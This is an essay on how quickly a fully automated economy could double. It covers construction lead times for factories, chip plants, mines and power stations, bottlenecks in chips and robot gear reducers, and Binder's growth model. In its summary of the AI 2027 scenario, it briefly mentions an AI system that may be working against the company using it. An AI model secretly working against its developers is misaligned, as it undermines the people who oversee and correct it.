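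Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of fast construction, and its building time depends on which start and end points are used. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), Tesla took 168 working days to go from permits to an electricity connection. The article calls this about six months, but with five-day weeks it is nearly eight. Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) counts eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. Tesla claimed ten months, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Shanghai* (2019). Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) puts the opening in January 2020 and implies that the factory took 12 months. China had approved the project in July 2018, according to Caixin Global (2021), so it took about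 a year and a half to go from approval to opening.

Binder cites the 168 days as if they were calendar days. This error is harmless because the growth model uses an effective lag of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year.

Tesla's battery plant in the same Shanghai district, a much smaller project costing $200 million, was also built quickly, taking nine months from groundbreaking to operation in 2024–25. Denain and Rivière think Chinese builders with unlimited money could finish a robot factory in about six to nine months at best. Ten to 12 months is more usual in China, and most Western countries need at least two years. Western firms can save time by converting an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months.

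Construction is only part of the job. Engineers also have to install and test precision equipment, develop the production process and train people to run it. All these figures assume human crews. AI workers could skip most of the training, because once one copy had learned a process, every other copy would know it. Urgency alone would save less time. Denain and Rivière note that, even with government funding, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War.

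Chip plants, known as fabs, take longer to build. In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and found that they took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average ranged from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia. It rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s for American fabs, but fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s for Chinese ones. These figures exclude time spent getting permits. American federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years across all kinds of projects in the 2010s, though many fabs never needed one. TechSpot recently reported a similar gap between Taiwan and the United States, with about 20 months for one very large Taiwanese fab and about 38 months for a typical American one.

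A large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, according to Semiconductor Digest. Builders lay 5,600 miles of cable and install 2,000 machines, each with about 50 connections to pipes, power and other services. Working 40 hours a week, 10,000 people would take 20 months to do 35 million hours of work, which happens to match the Taiwanese example. The same number of robots working day and night would need less than five months. A hundred thousand robots would not finish in two weeks, as the calculation implies, because they would get in each other's way and because some steps must wait for others, such as putting a roof on the cleanroom before installing a lithography machine.

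Building times vary more for power stations than for factories. The 648-megawatt Kamuthi solar farm in southern India was built in eight months in 2016. Siemens and its partners built three gas-fired plants in Egypt, totalling 14.4 gigawatts, in 27.5 months. The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan, one of the fastest-built large reactors ever, went from the start of construction to commercial operation in four years in the 1990s. The Vogtle 3 reactor, in the American state of Georgia, took more than ten years.

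Waiting for a turbine can take longer than building the gas plant that will use it. By 2025, makers of large turbines were quoting delivery dates around 2030 for new orders. Getting permission is often the longest stage of a transmission line project. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023.

### The dispute over mines

Mines appear to be the worst case. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, gives an average of 16 years from discovery to production for 232 projects. The 203 mines already operating took 14 years on average, and the other 29 will average nearly 30 if they open when expected. The International Energy Agency found a similar average of almost 17 years for 35 mines that opened in the 2010s, according to the Mining Association of Canada's *2023 Report* (2023).

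The delays also seem to be getting longer. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) reports an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of that rise probably comes from the choice of sample. The 2026 edition covers only mines that companies both discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025. In that sample, a mine that opened in 1999 took ten years at most, while one that opened in 2024 could have taken more than thirty.

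Building takes up little of this time. The investment site Crux Investor, using S&P's data, divides an average of 16.3 years into 12.3 for discovery, exploration and studies, 1.7 of waiting for construction to start, and 2.3 from then to first production. In Canada, the stages up to the end of the feasibility studies last nearly 26 months longer than the world average, but construction takes only 2.6 months longer, according to S&P Global.

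Permits explain much of the wait, and how long they take is a political choice. The Resolution copper project in Arizona is on land that Native American tribes hold sacred, and federal agencies have paused and withdrawn its permits at various times. If it opens in the mid-2030s, as its owner now suggests, it will have taken about 40 years. But VerWey quotes a 2021 White House report that gives ten years as a reasonable minimum for a new critical-minerals project, "independent of permitting activities". Developers still have to drill the deposit, test the ore and work out how to process it.

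A commenter under Forethought's post used the lead times of mines to argue that doubling every year was impossible. Unlike a robot factory, which can go almost anywhere, a mine has to be where the ore is. By the commenter's figures, exploration and studies take more than a decade, planning and permits another 1.8 years, and construction and start-up 2.6 years. On that timeline, raw material prices would soar long before new mines could open.

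Davidson replied by asking how much of that time was bureaucracy, and how much faster the work could go if robots did it day and night on ten times the budget. Davidson's main point was that even if every mine takes three years to build, the number of robots can still double each year if industry increases its number of mines eightfold in each three-year cycle. That would take a larger share of the robots' labour, which Davidson thought industry could manage because mines cost far less than the rest of its equipment.

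Davidson is right if the economy doubles every year. Suppose that mines make up 2 per cent of all capital and take three years to enter service, while everything else is ready immediately. With *a* = 0.8, the growth rate drops only from 0.80 to 0.70 per year, and the doubling time rises from ten months to 12. If mines were 10 per cent of all capital, growth would drop to 0.56, a doubling time of 15 months. The 2 per cent share is probably more accurate, since Binder puts mining at only about 1 per cent of output.

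The reply is weaker if mines really need a decade. An economy that doubled every year would have to start about a thousand mines for each one it needed today. But surveys and studies use few machines, so the penalty comes mainly from the two or three years of construction. Companies have also finished feasibility studies for some undeveloped deposits, including the 29 in Manalo's sample, and those could go straight to construction if governments allowed it.

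An economy that doubled every two weeks couldn't rely on new mines that took three years to build. Three years would span 78 doublings, so industry would have to begin about 3 × 10^23 mines for each one it needed at the time. That would be impossible however small a share of the capital stock mines made up. The economy could grow this fast for a few doublings by using existing mines harder, melting scrap and running down stockpiles, but to continue it would need a way of getting metal that takes only weeks to set up.

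The table applies Davidson's arithmetic to the other plants, counting only the time from the start of construction.

| Plant | Building time | Plants to begin for each one needed now, if industry doubles yearly | Doublings during construction, if industry doubles every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm (Kamuthi) | 8 months | 1.6 | 17 |
| Car factory (Tesla Shanghai) | 12 months | 2 | 26 |
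| Chip plant (world average) | 682 days | 3.6 | 49 |
| Gas plants (Egypt) | 27.5 months | 4.9 | 60 |
| Mine (average) | 2.3 years | 4.9 | 60 |
| Nuclear reactor (Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6) | 4 years | 16 | 104 |
| Nuclear reactor (Vogtle 3) | 10.4 years | about 1,300 | 271 |

The commenter also asked how anyone would finance a mine once rapid growth had pushed up interest rates. Davidson accepted that expensive capital would raise costs, and suggested that firms would save some money by building less durable equipment. This is the same objection as the one about lead times. In an economy that reinvests everything, the interest rate equals the growth rate, because a machine lent to a mine could have been making more machines instead. If industry doubles every year, materials committed three years early cost eight times as much, and forecasters should count that increase only once, as either interest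 or delay.

### Which delays would remain?

Robots can speed up physical work, but they can't by themselves shorten a queue or obtain a permit. A queue ends when suppliers expand or customers give up. In the steady growth that Binder models, every supplier expands at the same pace as its customers, so there are no queues.

Binder first allowed for delays with one figure for buildings and another for equipment. A later instalment of the series gives each industry its own figure and counts only the time needed to make and install things. A power transformer counts as three months of manufacturing, although buyers wait years for one. Airliners take nine to 12 months to assemble, and ships' hulls take about 12 months. Binder then removes all time spent on permits and cuts the remaining delays to the shortest that anyone has demonstrated, assuming that robots work around the clock and make as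 many parts as possible off site.

With those delays, growth in the emergency case falls from 0.79 to 0.68 per year, and the doubling time rises from 10.5 to 12 months. The simple lag equation gives the same slowdown if every piece of capital involves a wait of about 2.5 months.

Some building steps take a minimum amount of time because they depend on chemistry or heat. Concrete hardens through a reaction between cement and water, and engineers usually judge its strength after 28 days. Binder allows two weeks for precast parts. Heat and fast-setting cements can shorten the wait to a day or so, and a steel frame avoids much of it. Thousands of parts made off site can harden at once while crews do other work, though each part still needs time to harden. Furnace linings also need time to cure because they can crack if heated too quickly, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts.

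Commissioning, the work of bringing a finished plant up to full production, is harder to judge. Operators start a new refinery or steelworks in stages, find faults and shut parts of it down again. A new fab can spend months raising its yield, the proportion of chips that work. Binder adds a separate commissioning delay for 19 industries and assumes that advanced AI would cut it to about a third. This seems possible, because much of commissioning is diagnosis, and AI systems could share what they learned at every earlier plant. But the factor of three is a judgement, and Binder says AI wrote much of the appendix that contains these figures.

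An error in the equivalent wait would matter little if the economy doubled once a year. If the wait were five months instead of two and a half, the economy would double in 14 months instead of 12. For a flash economy, similar errors would be decisive. A silicon wafer spends about 90 days in the most advanced fabs, going back and forth between machines hundreds of times. If industry doubled every two weeks, it would be 86 times as large by the time the wafer came out. Binder assumes that AI could cut the 90 days to a month, but industry would still double more than twice in that time.

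Critch's factory-factories take six hours to assemble and double in a little over nine hours, so they meet the condition that the lag be about as short as the doubling time. The story is consistent on this point only if everything that supplies them, including the mines and the chip plants, can expand just as quickly.

### Are advanced chips the real bottleneck?

A commenter on Binder's first instalment suggested that advanced computer chips could be the main bottleneck, and that doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult. An automated economy needs chips for every worker it adds, and chip factories are among the slowest to build.

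Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that how fast industry can grow from what exists today is a separate question from how fast it could grow once its mix of plants suited rapid growth. On the second question, Binder didn't see how chips could be the constraint, because they make up a small part of the capital the economy needs, and the economy can compensate for a long lead time by building more chip plants. Binder acknowledged not having investigated this in detail, and said a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger industry in the data.

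Davidson's argument about mines also applies to fabs, and the numbers support it at the same rate of growth. At the average building time in VerWey's data, an economy doubling every year would have to start building 3.6 fabs for each one it needed. That is a smaller increase than the tenfold rise in robot and computing costs that Binder tested, and even with that rise the economy still doubled in just over two years with plants running at current hours.

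The commenter still doubted that any amount of spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought chips might hold growth back after the fourth doubling even if they didn't at the first. This concern has some basis, because the most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print the finest patterns, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine travels in 40 freight containers, according to VerWey. To make many more of them, ASML would need more mirrors and lasers from highly specialised suppliers, which would need new plants and equipment of their own.

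Delays in such a chain add up when demand jumps. If the mirror maker needs a year to expand, ASML another year after that, and the fab two more, the extra chips arrive four years later. Steady growth avoids this because each company starts building years before the new customers appear. When an industrial explosion begins, companies will not have started building on the scale required unless investors saw it coming. The commenter's worry therefore applies mainly during the changeover from today's economy, and Binder's reply mainly to the growth that follows.

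Another reply in the thread suggested using older kinds of chip, since lithography for the most advanced chips may be hard to expand quickly. Older chips need simpler machines, so industry could make far more of them, but they use more electricity and silicon for each calculation. Whether that would be tolerable depends on how much computing a robot worker needs.

The memory-chip shortage of 2026 is the best current example of chip production failing to keep up with demand. AI data centres need huge amounts of memory, and their owners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Chipmakers could not expand production fast enough, so AI companies outbid other customers for the output of existing plants.

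This counts against any forecast in which money alone produces more chips within months. It is weaker evidence about how fast chip production could grow in the long run. Memory makers have lost a lot of money by overbuilding, so they have good reason to hesitate before building for a boom that might end. Steady demand for chips in an automated economy would give them less reason to wait, but it wouldn't make fabs faster to build. At the average pace in VerWey's data, a memory plant started in late 2026 will begin production in the second half of 2028.

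## How soon could today's economy reach that pace?

An economy that doubles every year needs far more metal, machinery and construction than today's economy can supply. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, industry would first have to build the plants that make other plants. In Binder's model of this changeover, American energy production takes about four years to double, and about two more to double again. AI could raise output from existing factories sooner, but probably by much less than the tenfold gain that Forethought suggests.

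### Getting more from existing plant

The first gains could come from people, before there are many robots. Forethought imagines manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones, so that an AI system can watch each worker and suggest better ways to work. The system would also use the recordings to improve whole production lines and coordinate large projects as conditions change. In a summary of the research, Forethought expects output to rise tenfold "within a few years".

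Better individual work accounts for a factor of two. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, which suggests that some are worth about twice as much as others. One study of mostly manual jobs found that a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average output. If performance follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.6 times as much, and only about one worker in 700 does better. A similar study gives 1.9 times. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for AI finding better methods than today's best workers use.

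Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-run firms could triple output. The studies they use imply that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply its output by 1.7 to 3.7. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two standard deviations because AI could improve a firm's planning much faster than its machinery. Including the factor of two from office workers moving into manual jobs, the total comes to 12, which they round to about ten.

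One critic objected to the assumption that worker quality follows a bell curve. If it has a fat tail, with a few people many times better than average, bringing everyone closer to the best would gain much more than a factor of two. The critic argued that studies find a narrow range because they count things like dishes prepared, and that results such as profit vary far more. Davidson and Hadshar themselves cite a study that measured performance in dollars and found that workers one, two and three standard deviations above the middle were worth 2, 7 and 25 times as much as the median worker.

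Others in the exchange replied that even objective measures of output usually follow a normal distribution. They also doubted that coaching could turn an unproductive worker into one of the best in a thousand. The critic had no data on manual workers, so the question is still open.

Faster workers may not raise total output much, because they need more materials. If an appliance factory went from running 100 hours a week to 168 and its workers became twice as fast, it could make 3.4 times as many appliances, but it would need 3.4 times as much steel. If the steelworks could supply only a fifth more, the factory could make only a fifth more appliances, unless another customer gave up some steel or engineers designed a lighter appliance.

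Heavy industry has little room to run longer hours. One reader of Forethought's note pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run around the clock already, and mines nearly so. Power stations also run through the night, although grids keep some spare capacity for hours of peak demand. Light manufacturing has more room because it runs about 100 hours a week, but that figure is only a rough guide because the reader got it from an AI model.

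Binder's growth rates give a better estimate of the idle capacity. In that model, doubling the output of the same plant doubles the growth rate, so the ratio between two growth rates is roughly the ratio between the outputs. With free labour, growth rises from 0.61 per year at current hours to 0.85 in the emergency case, which implies about 1.4 times the output. Even running plant for all 168 hours of the week, the theoretical maximum, gives only 2.3 times. These are averages for an economy geared to heavy industry, but they suggest that existing plant could not produce close to ten times as many tonnes of goods.

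The value of output could rise much more than its weight. The reader who raised the problem of materials thought a tenfold gain was feasible if factories switched to more valuable products. A car weighs about two tonnes and a humanoid robot roughly as much as a person, so the materials in one car would be enough for more than twenty robots. Building robots that can drive existing cars would also take much less metal than replacing those cars with self-driving ones. Better repair and maintenance would keep old cars and appliances in use while factories made something else.

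Another reader thought the gain could exceed tenfold in poorer countries, where an AI-run company could hire low-paid, inexperienced workers and make them very productive. Forethought replied that the estimate fits the United States better and might be too low elsewhere. But poorer countries have fewer machines per worker, so their workers would run out of equipment sooner.

### Shifting towards heavy industry

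Once existing plant is working as hard as it can, growth depends on building more. Binder takes up this changeover in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starting with a simple calculation. Investors put a fraction *f* of today's output into a fully automated sector every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so by itself it would grow at the maximum rate *g*. If each dollar of yearly output needs *R* dollars of capital, the new sector produces as much as the whole of today's economy after

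T = ln(1 + *gR*/*f*) / *g* years.

Americans put about 13 per cent of GDP into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on *f*. With *g* at 0.6 per year and *R* at 3, the new sector would match the old economy in 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1 per cent of GDP, it would take 12.5 years. Investing 130 times less adds only eight years because 130 is about seven doublings, and the sector doubles every 14 months. A few determined investors could therefore start the process on their own.

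This calculation assumes that investors can spend their money on whatever equipment they need. In reality, the country's machine-tool makers and foundries can produce only so much, and an extra trillion dollars of orders would mostly raise their prices. Binder's full model accounts for this by dividing the American economy into 71 industries, each limited by the plant it already has. (The 398-product tables would have made the calculation too slow.)

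At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much each industry should produce and how much new plant it should get. Writing *x* for the list of outputs, *k* for the most that each industry's plant can produce, and *v* for the capacity added each year, the main constraints are

*x* ≤ *k*

*x* − *Ax* − *Dk* − *c* ≥ *Kv*.

Under the first line, no industry can produce more than its plant allows. Under the second, new plant must come from the output left after industries have used up materials (*Ax*), replaced worn-out equipment (*Dk*) and supplied consumers and foreign customers (*c*). *A*, *D* and *K* are the same tables of requirements as before. The planner may leave a plant idle, but an industry's capacity can't shrink faster than its equipment wears out.

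Binder holds consumption and net exports at today's level, so living standards neither fall nor rise. The constraints are all simple sums, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve even with thousands of unknowns.

The planner also needs a goal, such as making as much electricity or as many shoes as possible after ten years. Over a long enough period, the plans for these two goals are almost the same until near the end. The planner first invests in the mix of industries that expands capacity fastest, then grows the whole economy in that mix, and switches to electricity or shoes in the last few years. Economists call this the turnpike result, because a driver on a long journey does best to take the motorway even if it isn't the most direct route. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow described it in 1958.

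The industries expand at very different speeds. Machinery and metals double within months because they make up so little of today's economy that a modest share of its resources is enough to double them. They also must grow the most, since the sixteenfold rise in machinery's share of output would require four doublings even if total output stayed the same.

Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity. Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry uses energy. The table shows how long that output would take to reach two, four and eight times today's level if new plant started working immediately.

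| Assumptions | Twice today's energy output | Four times | Eight times | Doubling time at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours, free labour | 4.1 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Current hours, paying for robots and computing | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Emergency hours, paying for robots and computing | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years | 1.0 years |

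Paying for robots makes little difference, but longer hours save almost two years. In the emergency case, the second doubling takes 1.4 years and the third takes 1.1, by which time the economy is growing at close to its maximum rate. Most of the initial wait is therefore a one-off delay while the economy changes what it makes.

Construction delays lengthen that wait. If all new plant takes half a year to enter service, the first doubling in the emergency case takes 4.1 years instead of 2.4. The delay adds more than three times its own length because several rounds of building have to happen in sequence. Industry has to expand its machine shops before it can equip enough new steelworks, and it needs steel from those works to build power stations. With a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 5.6 years. The second doubling takes about two years with either delay. If people saved no more than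 half of the economy's output, the first doubling with a half-year delay would lengthen only from 4.1 years to 4.3.

Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for robots that build around the clock, which gives the figure of about four years. That delay is close to the best that builders achieve today, and the first automated projects would probably take longer while AI systems learned to run them. But the economy may have partly shifted towards automation and heavy industry before full automation arrives, which would save time. Binder does not estimate either effect.

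### Why scrapping existing plant saves little time

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in houses, shops, offices and hospitals. These would make up a smaller share of a fast-growing economy's capital, so some could be converted to other uses. Binder tests how much this would help by letting the planner demolish any industry's capital and recover part of the construction work, machinery and electronics that went into it. Even with an unrealistically high rate of recovery, energy output doubles only a few months sooner.

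Most existing buildings and machines are in use, and the planner has to keep consumption at today's level. Much of what could be spared is housing, which is of little use for manufacturing. Letting people postpone purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods helps little, since these make up less than 2 per cent of consumption.

American car makers converted their plants to military production during the Second World War. This fits the argument above, because conversion gave the country more tanks and aircraft but did not double its electricity supply. Similarly, a converted car plant could greatly increase the number of robots, since the world makes so few now, but it would add nothing to the supply of power or steel.

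The model also makes the first doubling look easier than it would be, because it leaves out much of the work of converting plants from one product to another. It treats each of the 71 industries as making a single product, so a plant that makes combine harvesters can start making machine tools the same day if both belong to the machinery industry. Real firms would need new tooling and new suppliers.

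Another favourable assumption is that the planner knows from the start what the economy will need for years ahead. Real investors would have to guess, and a machine-tool maker that expanded sixteenfold in two years would go bankrupt if the boom ended. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but established "very little about its likelihood". That is fair, because the four-year figure estimates how fast the changeover could go with today's methods if nearly everyone who controlled capital wanted it to happen.

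On the other hand, Binder holds net exports fixed, which rules out help from abroad. A country that led in AI could import machine tools and steel from countries that already make far more than they need. This might speed up that country's changeover a lot, though it wouldn't do the same for the world as a whole.

### Could robots arrive fast enough?

In Binder's emergency case, the number of humanoid robots grows from almost none to 20 million in about four years and to hundreds of millions by year eight. The model assumes that industry can make robots as readily as other machinery. Denain and Rivière, of the research group Epoch AI, test this assumption by looking at the factories and parts that robots require.

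Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, along with 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Output of humanoids was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière put little weight on that rate, because doubling output is easier from a few thousand machines than from a few hundred thousand, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or publicity. Four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security, are a better guide, and their output was doubling every ten months. Output of robotic arms, an older product, was doubling every eight years.

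A robot that could do most manual jobs would cause a sudden jump in demand. Denain and Rivière therefore examined how quickly production grew in past emergencies. The last column of the table converts their yearly growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year during the emergency | Doubling time during the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
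| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | almost none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 2.5 years |
| US and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | almost none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the cases judged most comparable, the emergency multiplied yearly growth by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying those multipliers to robots gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for the four-legged kind and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. The result depends on which cases are chosen, since synthetic rubber grew much faster than this range implies and drones grew more slowly.

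All of these are single products, so governments and companies could expand production quickly by taking metal, workers and factories from something else. Tank production fell sharply when the war ended. The wartime record supports the early part of Binder's model, in which machinery doubles within months, but it provides little evidence of how fast a country could double everything at once.

Factory space looks manageable. RoboFab, a plant owned by the robot maker Agility, covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. If it achieves 60 per cent of that target, it will make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these factories would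 take around 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. Most of those workers could train during construction.

Some of the parts are harder to get. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a precise gearbox that trades speed for strength. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, the type used in heavily loaded joints such as the hip. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids. It also makes roughly 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows. At four per robot, those are enough for 500,000 humanoids too. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, but it assumes that all of these reducers go into humanoids.

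Robots with better hands could need three or more times as many reducers, because some designs have dozens of small motors in each hand. Such hands may not be needed at first, since warehouse and light factory work doesn't always require great dexterity, and better software can partly make up for a simple gripper.

Production of reducers should be much easier to expand than production of chips. Manufacturers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need cleanrooms, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. If demand did surge, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are already plentiful, but precise screws, force sensors and position sensors would become scarce once production reached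 between one and three million robots a year.

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027, when firms are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Firms would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by then "clearly achievable" and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck with reducers, and probably simpler robots. Binder quotes their range as 5 to 15 million, which is their limit on reducer supply rather than their lower production forecast.

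Going from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million in three years means doubling every six to eight months. Binder's figure of 20 million robots after four years is broadly consistent with this if firms spend the first year building factories. At Binder's rate of four workers per robot, ten million robots would do the work of 40 million people, roughly 1 per cent of the world's workforce. That would be plenty to run the new factories but far too few to replace human labour in general.

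Denain and Rivière assume that people manage the expansion and do the factory work. They leave out AI systems that could plan the expansion better, and robots that could build factories or make parts for other robots. Both would speed it up, though the robots would do so only after the first few waves of production. They also assume a robot that can do most manual work, which nobody has built yet.

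One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is more sceptical and expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to "100 million or a billion" cheap, reliable robots. The speaker cites Waymo, whose driverless cars work but will still take years to deploy everywhere. The two views differ less than they seem to. If production reached 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million in 2034 and a billion in 2037, about six and ten years after the surge in demand. Denain and Rivière's lower figures would add another year or two.

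### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a much faster changeover. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee must decide whether the leading American AI company should keep using a system that may be working against it. In one ending, the company races ahead, and AI far more capable than people emerges by December 2027. In the other, the company slows down to make its systems safer, and AI that capable emerges in April 2028. Both endings include a rapid build-up of robots.

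The slowdown version of *AI 2027* starts from the roughly one million cars that American factories make each month, and estimates that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The scenario's AI company begins the conversion in February 2028, and production of all new kinds of robot is expected to reach a million a month by the middle of that year. In the race ending, production reaches that level at the end of 2028. America and China set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and the usual permits don't apply. Displaced office workers build the factories, following detailed instructions from AI through phones and smart glasses, much as Forethought describes.

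Replacing one car with one robot is a reasonable assumption, because Denain and Rivière find about the same output per square foot in car and robot factories. But it means a million robots a month would need about as much factory space as the entire American car industry. If all of them were humanoids like the one Denain and Rivière studied, making them would take 72 million planetary reducers a year, 24 times what the world makes now. Denain and Rivière think an increase of that size is plausible about three years after a surge in demand, but *AI 2027* would need it within a year.

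The comparison isn't exact, because the scenario's million robots include self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment, some of which need few reducers or none. AI designers might also find ways to do without reducers. But the factories would still need to be converted, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this happens about five times faster than in the Second World War, a figure they describe as a guess. They reason that almost a million superintelligent systems would be tracking every supplier and telling every worker which piece to install. As a precedent, they mention a data centre that Elon Musk reportedly built in about a tenth of the usual time, though they are very cautious about that claim.

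The zones in the race ending would double in about a year if they had to supply themselves, and they grow faster at first because they can buy materials and equipment from the rest of the economy. One of the scenario's reasons for expecting a doubling time of a year or less is that Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year, while the building probably weighs less than a million tonnes. This is weak evidence, because a car factory assembles metal that other plants mined, smelted and rolled. A fair comparison would also include the weight of those plants.

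In the race ending, the robot economy has filled its zones and spread over large parts of the ocean by early 2030, about two years after the build-up begins. In Binder's emergency case, American energy output hasn't doubled by then, with or without construction delays. To keep to the scenario's schedule, AI would have to invent much more productive machines very early on, as well as manage today's factories better.

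In January 2026, its authors pushed back the date by which AI would probably write software autonomously to the early 2030s, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That revision doesn't cover how fast factories could then convert to making robots.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts, in which America and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year under that plan, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work.

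## Could other production methods cut doubling to months?

A fully automated economy could probably double in four to eight months using methods that firms use now or have used since 1947. This is Binder's central estimate, and it is about twice as fast as growth with the average American methods of 2017. Doubling in weeks would require better technology. Forecasters usually predict such improvements by extending past falls in cost, which is much riskier when an economy is growing hundreds of times faster than any on record.

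### Why robots would change what firms build

Firms choose production methods to suit the prices they face. High wages lead them to buy machines that save labour, and low interest rates lead them to buy machines that last for decades. Plants also need offices, car parks and canteens because people work on site. Full automation would make labour very cheap and machines very valuable, because any machine could help build others.

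Binder contrasts a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but has far more machinery. Suppose both make the same amount of steel, with $10 million of machinery in the old mill and $20 million in the new one. If each worker earns $70,000 a year, the old mill pays $3.15 million a year more in wages. It saves only about $1 million a year in interest and wear, each at 5 per cent of the machinery's value, so the new mill is cheaper to run. But by Binder's figures, the robots and computing that replace one worker cost about $11,000. At that price, robots to staff the old mill would cost about half a million dollars more than robots to staff the new one, but the old mill needs $10 million less machinery.

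The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster the economy would grow if firms adapted to the new prices without inventing anything. Binder starts from the growth rate in the emergency case after construction delays, 0.68 per year, which doubles the economy in about a year.

### Four changes to today's methods

The first change is to stop providing for workers. A mining company that employs only robots doesn't need to buy lunches, run a payroll department or fit driver's cabs to its trucks. Binder goes through every product in the tables, cuts those that serve only people, and takes 10 per cent off the cost of plants and vehicles that are somewhat more expensive because people work in them. Legal, accounting and management services are harder to classify, because a firm run by AI still has to plan and keep accounts. Binder makes a crude guess at how much of them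 would remain. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings, both owned and rented. Growth rises to 0.88 per year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. Binder is more confident in this change than in the other three.

Firms could also run every plant more like the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets roughly 50 per cent more output than the average plant from the same inputs. Some of that gap reflects location, pricing or measurement error, which AI managers couldn't fix. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues trace about a third of the spread to management, research, computing and workers' education. Binder assumes that AI could close that third, for a gain of about 12 per cent in output, and assumes a gain of 10 per cent outside manufacturing. Half of the gain is saved labour, which hardly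 matters once labour is cheap, so growth speeds up only modestly.

Binder's estimate implies a much smaller gain than Forethought's guess that better management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. It is also better supported, because it leaves out differences that nobody has traced to anything a manager controls. But it can't account for managers better than any who exist today.

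The third change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Suppose one machine costs $100 and loses 5 per cent of its value each year, while another does the same job, costs $60 and loses 20 per cent. At 5 per cent interest, the durable machine costs $10 a year in interest and wear, and the flimsy one costs $15. In an economy that doubles every year, the interest rate is about 70 per cent, so the durable machine costs $75 a year and the flimsy one $54. Durability loses its value because the economy would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine would be a negligible part of the capital stock for most of that time.

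Binder has only rough estimates of how much cheaper equipment could get. Foundations have to carry a building's weight and cables have to carry their current, even if the owner plans to replace them soon. Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated the limit for each type of equipment from its own engineering judgement, without measurements. Binder isn't sure firms could reach all those limits, but if they did, this change alone would raise growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85 per year, with about half of the gain coming from buildings.

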